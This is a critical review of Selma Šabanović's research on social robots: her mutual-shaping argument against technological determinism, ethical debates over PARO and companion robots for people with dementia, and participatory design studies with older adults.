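# Selma Šabanović on the ethics of social robots and who is responsible for them

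## Her central claim: robots and society shape each other

Selma Šabanović holds a chair in informatics and cognitive science at Indiana University Bloomington, where she founded and runs the R-House lab for research on human-robot interaction. Her 2007 doctorate from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute is not in engineering but in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technical work and society affect each other. Her dissertation compared social robotics in Japan and the United States. She was editor in chief of the journal *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* for about six years from 2017, and she co-wrote the textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) with Bartneck, Belpaeme and three others.

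A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through social cues such as speech, gesture or touch. Examples include PARO, a therapeutic companion in the form of a baby seal, and ASIMO, a small humanoid that Honda developed between 2000 and 2018. Human-robot interaction, or HRI, is the field that studies and designs how people and robots interact, drawing on engineering, psychology, design and several social sciences. Bartneck and colleagues use the example of a warehouse robot to show what the field covers. If the robot only picks up a box in an empty building, its designers just have to deal with physics. Once it carries the box to a worker, they also have to work out how it should approach and what the worker will consider appropriate.

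Šabanović's central claim goes back to *Robots in society, society in robots*, a 2010 paper in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. In it, she argues for mutual shaping, the view that society influences how people design and use robots, while robots influence social values and practices. She found that the dominant view among the people who build social robots was technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, and that society adapts.

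### What the roboticists told her

The evidence comes from fieldwork between 2005 and 2007. Šabanović spent the spring of 2005 as a visiting scholar at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and the second half of that year at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. At both she did participant observation, taking part in the life of the group she was studying. She also went to robotics exhibitions and conferences, and interviewed 40 robotics researchers across the two countries, all in English and on condition of anonymity.

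Šabanović says she heard a one-way story in which engineers invent, companies look for a market, and the public adopts whatever arrives. She likens it to the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "science finds, industry applies, man conforms".

One reason people told this story was the history of the computer. A researcher at a Japanese telecommunications institute told Šabanović that nobody knew in advance how computers would change the way people live, and expected the same of robots. Bill Gates of Microsoft had drawn the parallel in *Scientific American*, where he foresaw a robot in every home. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that rising productivity has already given people in the West comforts that royalty could not have imagined a few centuries ago, and that intelligent robots will surely continue the rise. A researcher at Sony's computer science laboratories argued that a machine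 that merely equals a person does not sell. Computers sold because they do arithmetic a million times faster than people, so a robot has to outdo people physically by a similar margin. If all this is right, it makes sense to improve the machines and let the uses follow.

The researchers often presented robots as technological fixes, meaning technical solutions to problems that are social in origin. A researcher at Osaka University said that Japan would have many old people and few young ones, that nobody wants to live in a ghost town, and that seeing other people around is part of the quality of life. The researcher suggested that androids, robots made to look human, could provide some of that presence in simple exchanges of one to five minutes. Šabanović objects that this reduces "presence" to a brief encounter with a human-looking body. Once the researchers have named the social problem,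 they turn to justifying the technology and give little attention to how the problem came about.

Honda presented ASIMO in a similar way at a 2005 ceremony. The robot is four feet tall, so its camera eyes are level with those of someone in a chair or wheelchair. It can reach light switches and doors, and it can slow its steps at night to avoid waking the children. Honda also called ASIMO warm and approachable, but otherwise described only its functions and didn't consider what a family might think of having it in the house.

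Roboticists and architects at Waseda University built the Wabot House, which has areas for people, for robots and for both. They were looking for an environment that would suit both at a reasonable cost. A Toyota representative suggested a smaller change, putting electronic tags on the restroom and refrigerator doors because a robot has trouble telling them apart. Šabanović notes that the people making such plans had not yet considered the human residents' privacy and security, or what those residents would think of living there.

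### The argument against inevitability

Šabanović's argument starts in the laboratory, where anyone who builds a social robot has to decide what social interaction consists of, who the user is and what that user lacks. The design of the android for the emptying town, for example, reflects an assumption about what company is. She holds that engineers make such choices all the time, often without noticing, because they are focused on the technical problem.

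These choices favour some people and some ways of living over others. She cites earlier scholars who found that visions of domestic robots reproduced patriarchal family relations and gendered ideas of housework. To her, the optimistic forecasts seemed to assume an upper-middle-class customer much like the researchers.

The determinist view hides the choices people have about robots. If robots are coming anyway, in a form determined by the technology, people can only ask how to adapt. Šabanović calls this view a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who believe they have no say leave the decisions to experts, the experts keep deciding among themselves, and the belief comes to look true.

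Robots also shape society, in ways that are hard to predict from their capabilities. Her example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi studied in people's homes. After a Roomba arrived, teenagers and men who hadn't helped with the cleaning began to do so, and some households named the machine.

Some steps in the argument are better supported than others. It is hard to dispute that design contains social choices, and Sara Ljungblad and Mafalda Gamboa make the broader claim in *Critical Perspectives in Human–Robot Interaction Design* (2025) that any research builds on moral or political values. Šabanović's claim that talk of inevitability becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy by making people passive may well be true, but it is about the public, and she interviewed researchers. She supports it with earlier writers on technology and has no data of her own.

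### The trouble with "acceptance"

Roboticists commonly ask how to get society to accept robots, and Šabanović thinks this is the wrong goal. A researcher at Tokyo Metropolitan University told her that almost all the companies interested in home robots had the technologies and lacked only the applications. They were looking for uses that would persuade people to take what the laboratories had already made. By the time the public is involved in such a process, the money spent on hardware, software and labour and the designers' agreements with one another have fixed much that could have been different.

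Šabanović calls for robots that are "socially robust, rather than merely acceptable". The paper doesn't define robustness concisely, but the idea is fairly clear. People with different values and different stakes in a robot should help decide early on, through participatory design, what it is for, how it will be used and what it will come to mean. She expects robots made this way to cope better in settings their designers did not foresee.

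Her argument gives another reason to distrust acceptance, though she does not spell it out. People who think robots are inevitable may accept them out of resignation, and a survey that records only acceptance would not distinguish them from people who approve.

However, Šabanović's own material shows that acceptance need not mean passivity. A researcher from Tokyo Metropolitan University, perhaps the same one, said that there is no reason to make a technology if society will not accept it. This researcher complained that society does not interact with engineers, and wanted applied research to begin from what users request. Acceptance in this sense is closer to a public veto over what researchers build. Šabanović rightly quotes the remark as a sign that some roboticists want more dialogue. The remark also suggests that her objection is not to acceptance in general, but to seeking it after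 the important decisions have been made.

### How far the evidence reaches

"Dominant" is a strong word for the determinist view, since Šabanović does not report how many of the 40 researchers held it or how many said something at odds with it. Several of the most sweeping statements came from outside the interviews. Gates was writing in a magazine and Brooks in a popular book, and a company representative praised ASIMO at an awards ceremony, where expressions of doubt were unlikely. Her reading of this talk is persuasive, but what people say about robots is only indirect evidence of how they design them. She concedes that the determinist narratives do not interfere with the daily work of building robots, but she thinks the difficulty begins when the robots leave the laboratory.

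The fieldwork is also about twenty years old, but there are signs that the determinist view persists. The editorial *Responsible Robotics* (Brandão, Mansouri and Magnusson, 2022) cites her paper on roboticists' technological optimism and on how their social background influences the direction of research. Karolina Zawieska's article *The Iron Cage of Social Robotics* (2025) discusses the belief, still popular in parts of the field, that social robots are or soon will be part of everyday life. Acceptability also remains a goal. A study by Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025) is titled *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*, which combines the aim she criticised with the consultation she recommended. None of these papers repeats the interviews, so they cannot show whether the determinist view is as common as it was.

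Another difficulty is that Šabanović's design recommendations need a premise that mutual shaping does not contain. She admits that the framework gives no recommendations directly, so she extrapolates them. The main one is that designers should question what a technology will mean for different groups throughout the design process, not just once the robot is finished. But if robots and society always shape each other, they do so even when a closed laboratory designs the robot, so the description alone gives the laboratory no reason to involve anyone else. The reason could be that people whom a robot affects ought to have a say in it, or that robots designed with their help turn out better. She seems to believe both. The first claim needs a moral argument, while the second is empirical, and field studies could count for or against it.

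The strength of her argument also depends on which kind of determinism she is arguing against. She accepts that what a technology makes possible shapes how people produce and use it, but she rejects the idea that technology drives history. The Roomba is enough to answer someone who thinks that capabilities settle everything. A more moderate determinist would say only that cheap and capable robots will spread and change daily life whatever anyone intends, much as the personal computer did. The 2010 paper is less effective against that view. Its best reply is a quote from a Kyoto University researcher, who observed that people use computers and mobile phones for things far from their original purpose. Users therefore did shape those machines, though mostly after buying them.

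### The textbook and the 2025 chapter

The textbook she co-wrote is in tension with these views. Its section on attitudes starts from a forecast of rising robot sales and calls society's acceptance a remaining challenge. Research on attitudes "and how to change them", Bartneck and colleagues write, "is necessary to increase society's acceptance of robots". This is close to the view Šabanović criticised in 2010, that robots are coming, the public's attitude is the obstacle, and researchers should try to change it.

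Šabanović may not have written that sentence herself, since the book has six authors and this section draws on work about ambivalence towards robots by one of the others, the social psychologist Friederike Eyssel. The next section argues for giving potential users a more substantive part in decisions about robots, and the chapter ends by asking researchers to consider whether their robots should reproduce existing practices or challenge them. Still, her name is on the whole book, which does not reconcile the aim of getting people to accept robots with the aim of giving them a say in how robots develop. Finding out what people think of robots, including their mixed feelings, is useful for both aims, but persuading them to accept more robots serves only the first. The introduction combines both attitudes in one sentence, telling students that robots "will be part of our future" and that they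 should therefore seize the chance to shape it.

Šabanović maintains her position in a chapter she wrote alone, "Designing for Social Embeddedness", in *Designing Interactions with Robots* (2025), a handbook she edited with Maria Luce Lupetti, Cristina Zaga, Nazli Cila and Malte Jung. She writes that "robots alone are not the drivers of social changes". She uses "socially embedded" to mean that social context, norms and values affect a robot at every phase, from the first idea through its construction to the changes people make once they have it. Most of the chapter introduces methods for working with users on that basis.

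Two things have changed since 2010. First, her criticism now extends to pessimists. Some people fear that robots will take their jobs, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle has warned that robots will leave us lonelier, while others hope that robots will relieve ageing societies. Šabanović's chapter treats these hopes and fears together because they often share the determinist assumption that the mere availability of robots will bring about change.

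The evidence has also shifted from what roboticists say to what happens when people use robots. Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi studied a delivery robot in a hospital and found that the kind of patient on a wing, and the intensity and emotional tone of the work there, could determine whether nurses appreciated or loathed the robot. Šabanović describes a feedback loop in which a robot's design and its setting influence each other, with good or bad results. Nursing staff in an eldercare facility who saw PARO do some good devised their own uses for it. But early users of self-driving cars trusted them too much and stopped paying attention, which led to accidents, some of them fatal.

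The hospital study supports her thesis better than anything in the interviews. The robot's capabilities cannot explain why one wing welcomed it and another did not, so the difference has to lie in the setting. This supports the half of mutual shaping in which society determines what a robot turns out to be. The chapter offers less evidence for the other half, in which robots change people's values and practices and those changes then influence the next design. The staff who found new uses for PARO changed their own practice and left the robot as it was. Šabanović counts such adaptation as part of design, which on her account continues until people stop using the technology, so the link from use back to design holds partly by definition. Her chapter does not describe a robot whose later versions visibly changed because of how people had used it, which would be stronger evidence.

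## Companion robots, deception and attachment among vulnerable users

PARO is a socially assistive robot, meaning a social robot designed to help people through interaction, for example in therapy or care, rather than through physical labour. Many of the people who hold it have dementia, and some mistake it for a living animal. For twenty years critics have argued that this kind of help rests on deception.

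### The case against imitated care

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, made what is now the classic argument. They accept that some old people will grow fond of robots, feel loved by them and be happier for it, but they object that this happiness depends on a mistake. A robot doesn't care about anyone, so a person who feels cared for by one is wrong about it, perhaps without noticing. Most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life. Most of us would refuse to trade our lives for it, because we want the world to be a certain way, and the machine changes only our experience of it. By that standard, the robot leaves the old person no better off, and anyone who supplies it to produce the illusion is manipulating them, even if the motive is kind.

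Sparrow and Sparrow also doubt that a robot can be a companion at all. Friends and pets have needs of their own, often inconvenient ones, and this is part of what makes the relationship worth having. Manufacturers advertise robot pets partly as less demanding, and owners can switch them off. Sparrow and Sparrow also expect managers to replace people with robots, whatever the designers intend, because staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Even a robot cleaner could do harm, since some residents get much of their human contact from the cleaner.

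Turkle (2006), in *Diary*, describes a woman in a nursing home outside Boston whose son had broken off contact with her. As she sat with PARO, she came to believe that it was depressed too. She stroked the robot and told it that it was tough out there. Turkle isn't sure how much a pet would have understood of the woman's situation, but she is certain that PARO "understood nothing". PARO's eye contact and response to touch were enough to make the woman feel understood. Turkle worries that an exchange like this can feel good and still be morally bad for us. If she is right, we can't decide whether old people should have these robots just by finding out that they like them.

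The Sparrows' argument is weakest where it assumes that the benefit requires a false belief. They concede in a footnote that someone might enjoy a robot with no illusions about it, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but unlikely to do much lasting good. They offer no evidence for that. They also count unconscious responses to a robot's behaviour as delusions, so almost anyone who enjoys PARO would count as deluded. Yet people cry at films, and few would say the film has deceived them. The argument is much stronger when the person sincerely believes the robot is alive or cares about her, and dementia makes such beliefs more likely.

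### What the textbook says

The textbook that Šabanović co-wrote discusses these questions in its section on ethics, where the views are again those of all six authors jointly.

Bartneck and colleagues ask students to imagine that researchers give their grandmother a robot companion for three weeks. It invites her to play memory games, asks whether she slept well and never argues with her. She becomes quite attached to it. Then the researchers come back, have her fill in some questionnaires and pack up the robot, and she feels lonelier than she did before it came.

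The researchers do not lie to her. They say at the start how long the robot will stay, and she may understand perfectly well that it is a machine. Withdrawal is therefore a separate problem from deception, and honesty alone does not solve it. Cynthia Breazeal, for example, led the design of Kismet, a robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and had to leave it behind when she finished her doctorate because the laboratory had paid for it. According to Turkle's essay, she described a sharp sense of loss, though hardly anyone can have known better what Kismet was.

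The textbook cites work from Šabanović's lab among the evidence that people become attached easily, and says that researchers "clearly need" to consider the consequences of taking a robot away. It doesn't say how they should do so. Researchers might leave the robot behind, reduce the visits gradually, or decide against recruiting very lonely people, and these choices would lead to quite different studies.

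Some deception comes from the research method. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person controls a robot that the participants believe is acting on its own. Bartneck and colleagues warn that this raises people's expectations and may leave them thinking that robots are more advanced than they are. They don't tell students to avoid the method, and they note that experimenters commonly conceal what they are studying. Explaining the deception afterwards can correct most participants' beliefs, but it helps less when someone will have forgotten the explanation by the next day.

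Researchers have also used robots to persuade people to exercise or keep to a healthy diet. In their textbook, Bartneck and colleagues see an ethical problem when the robot exploits its social bond with a user who has not explicitly consented and does not understand how it influences them, even if the new habit is good for that person. But they admit that deception and manipulation "remain ill-defined", and they give no test for when persuasion becomes exploitation.

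On the central dispute, they summarise Sparrow and Sparrow as holding that a meaningful relationship needs two parties capable of reciprocal affect and concern, so that even superb robotic care would be unethical. The summary omits the charge of deception, on which the original argument mainly rests. They also report Turkle's doubts about whether a robot's expressions of feeling are authentic. They suggest that people might be "quite satisfied" with sympathetic responses from a robot that feels nothing, but leave open whether anyone should promote such bonds.

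The answer key is less cautious than the chapter. Exercise 12.4 lists five statements about robot companions, and the appendix marks two as true. One is the modest claim that robots could set unrealistic expectations for relationships between people. The other is that imitated reciprocal affect "can never be as meaningful as authentic affect", a substantial philosophical claim that the chapter attributes to critics without arguing for it.

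The two can be reconciled. A phone call may mean less than a visit and still be worth making, so someone could accept the answer key but reject the Sparrows' conclusion that robot companionship is unethical. The next chapter leans toward this position, suggesting that robots able to imitate human interaction reliably could do a lot to relieve loneliness. It would be a sensible position, but the book never sets it out, and it would still have to address the problem of people who mistake the imitation for real interaction.

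### Her studies of PARO

Šabanović's own evidence comes largely from eldercare in Bloomington, Indiana. In summer 2012, she and her colleagues introduced the robot PARO into a form of group therapy that gives people with dementia controlled sensory stimulation in a relaxing setting. PARO's soft fur, movements and seal-like sounds give participants something to touch, watch and hear.

In *PARO robot affects diverse interaction modalities in group sensory therapy*, Šabanović, Bennett and colleagues (2013) observed ten nursing-home residents over seven weekly sessions. They found that PARO increased the residents' visual, verbal and physical interaction, in ways that differed between those handling the robot and those sitting nearby. Activity grew steadily over the sessions, which the researchers take as a sign that the increase was not just due to novelty.

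A companion paper by Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2013), *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults*, used video of the same group. All ten residents were over 65, with mild to severe dementia, and most used wheelchairs. Attendance was voluntary, and six or seven people usually came, but only three came consistently. At first the therapist put PARO in the middle of a small table, where some residents looked at it and others ignored it. She then began taking it from person to person, stroking it and asking things like "Isn't it cute?" After that the residents were more willing to interact with the robot and with one another. The time they spent touching and talking to PARO tended to rise over the study but dropped slightly in the last two sessions.

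The steady growth is hard to interpret because the therapist changed her method during the study and there was no comparison group. Some of the increase may be due to her. The therapists said steady progress was difficult to identify, because residents' reactions depended on how they were that day. Takanori Shibata, who created PARO, lent the team the robot. The observations are detailed and believable, but they are weak evidence that PARO by itself caused a lasting improvement.

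In *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2013) studied how people used the robot without an organised session. For three months, they left it on a table in the public areas of a nursing home for an hour at a time, two or three times a week. On average, 47 people were present each time. About nine looked at PARO, about three petted it and hardly anyone held it. Residents, staff and visitors all ignored it more often than not. Residents with dementia tended to take an interest after a member of staff or a relative had shown them what to do, or after they had seen another resident talking to it.

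In *Socializing robots* (2016), Šabanović and Wan-Ling Chang built a more general argument on their nursing-home observations and on Šabanović's research into how Shibata's laboratory designed PARO. They argue that a robot's sociality emerges between the robot and the people around it, as designers, users and others act towards it and make sense of it. They reject the usual idea that sociality is a property of the machine, such as a humanlike face or an ability to read social cues. Their argument applies the idea of mutual shaping to a single room, and it helps explain why the same robot seal could sit ignored on a table one week and later engage a group.

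### Whether the people around the robot answer the objection

This account answers part of the criticism. If PARO gets residents talking to one another, the company they gain is real. One woman in the therapy group usually had very short conversations, if any, and had sat beside the same neighbour more than three times without communicating. At a session outdoors, she talked to that neighbour spontaneously and continuously while one or the other held PARO. Neither woman had to believe anything false about the robot. The Sparrows' fear that robots will replace human contact doesn't apply here either, because the session needed a therapist throughout. However, the study can't rule out that being out in the sunshine helped as much as PARO may have.

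But residents also talked to PARO itself. One of them, whom Chang and colleagues call R-E, usually addressed it as if it were a real animal, even though she had spoken with the researchers about its being a robot. Once, when she couldn't work out what it was looking at, she kept asking it, became frustrated, and finally said "Are you mad at me?" and "Do you want me to leave?" The Sparrows worry about people made happy by an illusion, but this one made R-E unhappy, although she had been told the truth beforehand.

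Chang and colleagues attribute such episodes to social cues that made no sense in context, and conclude that designing the robot to give appropriate cues at the right time remains a challenge. Better cues might well have spared R-E some distress, but they would also have made PARO more convincing as an animal, which is what the critics object to.

If the people around PARO help to make it social, as the relational account holds, they also help to sustain any false belief that results. When the therapist told a woman with severe dementia "You are going to visit him", she was encouraging the woman to take part, but also speaking of a machine as someone. Something similar has been reported outside Bloomington. In *Potenziale und Herausforderungen von sozialen Robotern für Beziehungen älterer Menschen*, Zöllick, Rössle and colleagues (2021) reviewed eleven articles on social robots and older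 people's relationships. In one of them, a study of care workers' experience with PARO, people in care took the robot for a living creature and nobody corrected them.

It is not obvious that somebody should have told her the seal is a machine. A person with mild dementia may be able to understand this and enjoy the seal anyway. Someone with severe dementia may forget the explanation within minutes or find it upsetting each time, and repeating it would do little for her. The Sparrows propose to settle the ethics of care robots by a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people questions experts at length before voting. Such a poll could show what older people in general would accept, but a woman who can't understand what she is holding would still not have consented.

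So for this PARO user, the work of Šabanović and her co-authors mostly shifts the objection from whether the robot deceives her to what her carers may let her believe. The second question is more useful because carers, unlike the robot seal, can change what they say. But knowing how people make a robot social does not settle when they ought to do so.

### Refusal and persuasion

The same woman with severe dementia answered "No" when the therapist announced the visit. Later the therapist put PARO in her arms anyway, and she held it, petted it and described how it moved. Chang and colleagues present this as an example of how well she responded to the therapist's suggestions. They may be right, and their study shows that many residents needed prompting to join in at all. Her pleasure afterwards suggests that the therapist had judged her well, but it doesn't mean she had agreed.

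Staff also used PARO outside the group. When one resident was reluctant to get up, they brought her the robot to give her more reason to leave her bed. Another, whose dementia made her agitated, usually became angry and screamed when the housekeeper changed her sheets. A caregiver gave her PARO beforehand to calm her.

These cases are close to what the textbook warns about, since staff were using a resident's response to a robot to influence what she did, and she may not have understood that. Yet it is hard to argue that the caregiver should have left the second woman to scream. It is reasonable to require explicit consent and full understanding when a robot prompts a healthy adult to exercise, but for people with dementia, those requirements would count against some uses that seem kind. Either the standard has to be different for them or somebody else has to consent on their behalf, and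 the textbook doesn't say which.

There is also some doubt about how well these uses work. The therapists in Bloomington thought one-to-one contact with PARO was more successful than the group sessions. Zöllick and colleagues summarise a study of 71 nursing-home residents with dementia in which PARO improved well-being when used as therapy but had no effect on the measured outcomes when staff used it to support care tasks.

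### Loss, unease and robots that talk

A 2021 review by Zöllick and colleagues found benefits for loneliness, communication, mood and stress, though mostly in care institutions and over short periods. In one randomised trial with 40 participants, PARO reduced loneliness but did not change depression or quality of life. The review found that there was not yet enough evidence on long-term effects. This gap also matters for the textbook's grandmother, because a study that ends when the robot is taken away cannot show how losing it affects people.

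People can feel the loss of a robot even when no one has taken it away. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh says that people have thought robotic pets were dead when the batteries ran out. These people believed that an animal had died, whereas Breazeal knew that what she missed was a machine. A carer who has not corrected the belief then has to either explain that the pet was never alive or recharge it and appear to revive it.

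Older people who can tell a robot from a living companion may still object to the imitation. The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* quotes an overview from McMaster University in Canada, which reported that older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person but still regarded a relationship with a humanoid robot as "counterfeit, a deception". They may feel differently about a robot seal, but their unease gives carers a reason to ask people about such robots early, while they can still say how they would want to be treated if they developed dementia.

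Companion robots that run on language models make the problem harder. PARO only makes seal noises, so residents and staff can decide for themselves what the robot is. Šabanović and her colleagues call this interpretive flexibility and value it. A robot that tells a lonely woman it missed her leaves much less to interpretation, and it can sustain the illusion without a therapist in the room. No statement by Šabanović or her lab since 2025 on the ethics of such companions was found. The 2024 textbook mentions start-ups selling artificially intelligent companions, with modest success so far, and says that reliable imitation of human interaction could be "extremely helpful in relieving feelings of boredom and loneliness". It doesn't discuss how a talking companion should answer an owner who asks whether it loves her.

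## Involving users in design, and what that can and cannot do

PARO was already a finished product when it reached the Bloomington nursing homes. Residents could pet it or ignore it, but had no part in deciding what it should be. Since 2010, Šabanović has called for participatory design, which would involve a robot's future users much earlier.

### The case for starting early

People who join a project only at the end can change little about the robot. They can say whether they like its voice, but the designers have already decided that it will talk. When designers rely on their own sense of social life, Šabanović calls it "designing for me," a phrase she borrows from the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied artificial intelligence researchers. Roboticists who do this can easily go wrong because their users may have quite different backgrounds and experiences.

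Šabanović also objects to the field's reliance on laboratory experiments. The researcher chooses the question, stages the encounter and interprets the result. Participants don't get an open chance to describe the robot in their own words or say that something else matters more. She grants that experiments add to knowledge step by step, but thinks they are a poor way for a young field to find its big questions.

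This is a good argument about where questions should come from, but experiments are still just as useful for answering them. Šabanović's own PARO therapy sessions would have been more informative with a comparison group.

### From watching users to designing with them

The 2010 paper recommends four ways of working, and they differ a good deal in how much say they give users.

One way to involve users in design is to test robots in real settings. At a 2005 artificial intelligence conference, Šabanović and her colleagues had a robot called GRACE play "social tag" with the attendees. It had to find a person in a pink hat by asking people to show it the way. The team analysed videos of the game and found that several of their design assumptions were wrong. People preferred to approach GRACE in groups rather than alone, and their reactions depended heavily on the social situation. The team had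 tested the robot closer to the laboratory beforehand, but people who were free to join in or walk away behaved in far more varied ways.

People at an AI conference are not typical of the general public, so the preference for groups might not hold in a hospital. The test was still worth doing, because it showed the designers that they had been wrong about how people would interact with the robot. But as Šabanović acknowledges, such a test needs at least a prototype.

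Designers can study the setting before they build anything. Jodi Forlizzi and two colleagues studied older people's homes, activities and relationships, and drew design recommendations from what they found. Unlike the Wabot House researchers, they began with homes as people already lived in them.

"Outside-in design" combines observation and testing in a repeated cycle. Designers study the social setting to decide what the robot must do, then use people's experience of the robot to judge whether it works. Šabanović and her colleagues tried this with shadow puppetry. They observed people interacting, worked out which behaviours a robot puppeteer would need, and built models of the interaction. The robot then performed with people, who answered a survey about how interactive it seemed.

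In all three approaches, researchers learn more about users by observing or surveying them, but the researchers still make the decisions. Only designing with users changes this. Šabanović wants stakeholders, meaning anyone directly affected by the robot, to help decide which applications are worth developing and how people will use them. Her example is Neighborhood Networks, a project in which community members designed robotic devices and used them to investigate their surroundings.

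*LEADOR* (2021), a method for designing autonomous social robots with users from start to finish, adopts all four recommendations. It argues that participatory design and testing in real settings offer the best chance of building a robot that does the most good once deployed. That may well be right, but it assumes that somebody will deploy the robot. A project can consult people at length about what a robot should do without asking whether they want one.

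### Who sets the question

Eight approaches accompany Šabanović's 2025 chapter in the handbook edited by Lupetti and colleagues, and two of them are meant to give participants more control over the question itself. Other researchers describe the approaches, and Šabanović explains in the chapter why she thinks they are useful.

Hee Rin Lee's collaborative map-making begins with three keywords, which in her work with older adults were "home", "aging" and "you". Each participant writes fifteen related words on separate notes, marks the most important, sorts the notes into groups and explains the result. One woman's groups included daily decisions, unfulfilled dreams and "will I still be me". Loss of ability was never the main issue on these maps, although it is commonly the starting point for designing robots for older people. Participants wanted to become more resilient and to build on what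 they could still do.

None of the steps involves a robot, so participants can describe their lives without having to think of a use for one. Lee chose the keywords, though, so ageing was a topic before participants wrote anything, and some of them might not have brought it up themselves.

Katie Winkle describes co-design, in which participants have as much authority as the designers over what the project makes and why. She advises researchers whose agenda is already fixed to consider calling their work participatory design instead. In her example, teenagers at a two-week summer school decided what would count as better group work, designed a robot's actions to support it, and controlled the robot while their classmates worked. The teenagers had a lot of freedom, but the brief was to design a robot assistant for groups, so they could not have concluded that groups work better without one.

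Winkle's advice suggests a simple test for any such project, which is whether the participants could have changed its direction.

### Ten women and a robot seal

Šabanović has worked on several projects with older adults diagnosed with depression. *A Robot of My Own* (Šabanović, Chang and colleagues, 2015) applied participatory design to socially assistive robots for those living independently. The 2017 follow-up by Lee and colleagues, *Steps Toward Participatory Design of Social Robots*, also involved the older adults' therapists. It started from concerns the participants themselves had identified and developed ideas for robots from their understanding of what robots could do.

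*More than just friends* (Randall, Bennett and colleagues, 2019), co-authored by Šabanović, shows most clearly what happened next. The researchers recruited ten women aged 56 to 67 through an outpatient mental health clinic in a midwestern American city. All ten had depression and a physical illness, lived in their own homes and had low incomes. Eight of the clinic's clinicians took part separately.

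In the first session, the women watched videos of four robots, handled PARO and talked about what a robot might do for them. In another, they examined the sensors the researchers planned to use: an activity tracker for the women to wear and a collar for PARO that recorded light, sound and movement. Each woman then had PARO at home for four weeks. She could use it as she liked but was not to sleep with it or take it out of the house. The researchers interviewed the women weekly and tried to phone them every day. Seven of the ten came to a final session to discuss the experience and suggest designs.

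At the start, eight women wanted some kind of home robot, and all eight wanted it to give reminders about things like medication or appointments. Six wanted it to call for help in a medical emergency, and five wanted a security system. Only four spoke of needing companionship.

That is awkward, because the team had concentrated on companion robots partly because of what older adults with depression had said in earlier participatory studies, where participants had also clearly preferred PARO. These answers need not conflict, since someone can like PARO best of the robots on offer and still want one that reminds her to take her pills. But they show how much the result of a consultation depends on what the researchers ask. Randall and colleagues concluded that companionship alone was not enough to keep many of the women interested in using such a robot at home long term.

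### What a month at home changed

In *Critical Perspectives in Human–Robot Interaction Design*, Ljungblad and Gamboa say that even participatory design does not guarantee robots that users want, and they cite a 2016 paper that Šabanović co-wrote. People may tell researchers what seems polite or socially acceptable, and a robot in the room can "steal the show". In research on assisted feeding, for instance, people may react to the feeding device and never discuss what matters to them about a meal.

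Having participants keep the robot at home for a month is a good way to address the problem of politeness. One woman was delighted with PARO at the first session and called it "a friend forever". After living with it, she compared it to a dog that she didn't want to keep but couldn't bear to send to the pound. Another had said that going from her dogs to a robot would be "quite a jump", but she grew attached to PARO within about a week. From a single workshop, researchers would have wrongly concluded that the first woman would be a keen user and that the second would refuse the robot.

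The women also came up with some design ideas only after living with the robot. Two wanted a robot that could sit or stand and would mould itself more comfortably to the body. At first, some worried about how several people in a household would share a robot, but by the end they tended to see PARO as their own and wanted to control who else could touch it.

*Situated Participatory Design* (2023) includes a similar step in its method for working with older adults. Participants design an interaction and try it in a realistic simulated deployment. Care staff and other stakeholders then reflect on the result.

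Living with a robot does less to address the second problem. The women's discussions began with videos of robots and a PARO to hold, so they were unlikely to conclude that they needed something else entirely, such as more frequent visits from a therapist. Lee's maps address this problem better because they are made before any robot is introduced.

Several women in the study wanted a dog or cat instead of a seal, and a colour other than white, because white would show the dirt. They said so both before and after the month, but PARO is a commercial product and its design did not change. The wish for a robot that suits the individual carried over into later work. Collins, Henkel and colleagues, again including Šabanović, held three sets of workshops with people living with depression and with clinicians, and produced guidelines for a personalised therapeutic robot.

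By Winkle's test, the women had real influence over what a future robot should do but very little over whether the project should be about robots. Randall, Šabanović and Chang (2018), in *Engaging older adults with depression as co-designers of assistive in-home robots*, had already set the aim of helping people live independently for longer. They invited clinicians partly because clinicians are "important advocates for using assistive technology". This is an odd reason, since an advocate is not the most likely person to say that a robot is the wrong solution. In the 2019 study, however, the clinicians did worry about cost, damage to the robot and their legal liability.

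Clinicians and patients could also want different things. Two clinicians suggested that PARO should need looking after, to give a depressed person a sense of purpose. But the woman who compared PARO to an unwanted dog complained that it was already "a lot of responsibility". Involving both groups revealed the disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose view the design will follow.

### The costs of taking part

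Taking part in a design study can leave a person worse off in some respects. The woman who had doubted that a robot could follow her dogs said it comforted her in times of stress, and she still missed it at the final session, months after the researchers had taken it away. Her experience resembles the textbook's story of the grandmother who loses her robot companion, but it happened in a study meant to give users a say in design. The month with the robot may also have helped the participants. Their depression scores fell, but they continued their usual treatment throughout, and their loneliness and general functioning did not improve.

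The people with the most at stake may also find it hardest to stay involved. Of the three women who missed the final session, one had a scheduling conflict and the other two did not respond to repeated messages. Randall and colleagues say that people in this group often become unreachable when their depression gets worse. If that happened here, the final design ideas came from the women who were coping better.

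The researchers probably could not have avoided this entirely. They could have held the last interview at home, or asked for design ideas during the weekly visits instead of mostly waiting for a meeting. The clinicians could speak for absent patients to some extent, but the disagreement over looking after PARO shows that they would not always say what the patients would.

### Privacy

Before the month began, seven of the ten women were willing to share sensor data with medical staff and family, but only two would share it with an outside robot developer. The women generally thought sharing was good, provided they controlled who saw the data. Six also had concerns about privacy or hacking when they talked about home robots in general.

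These are statements of intention, made to researchers who were about to lend the women a robot with sensors on it. Even so, the gap between seven and two shows that the women's comfort with data collection depended on who would receive the data, which a general question about data collection would have missed. Most of them would not be comfortable with a company that both sells a robot and stores its recordings. This difficulty arises with PARO itself, because the data it collects directly is proprietary, so the researchers used a separate collar.

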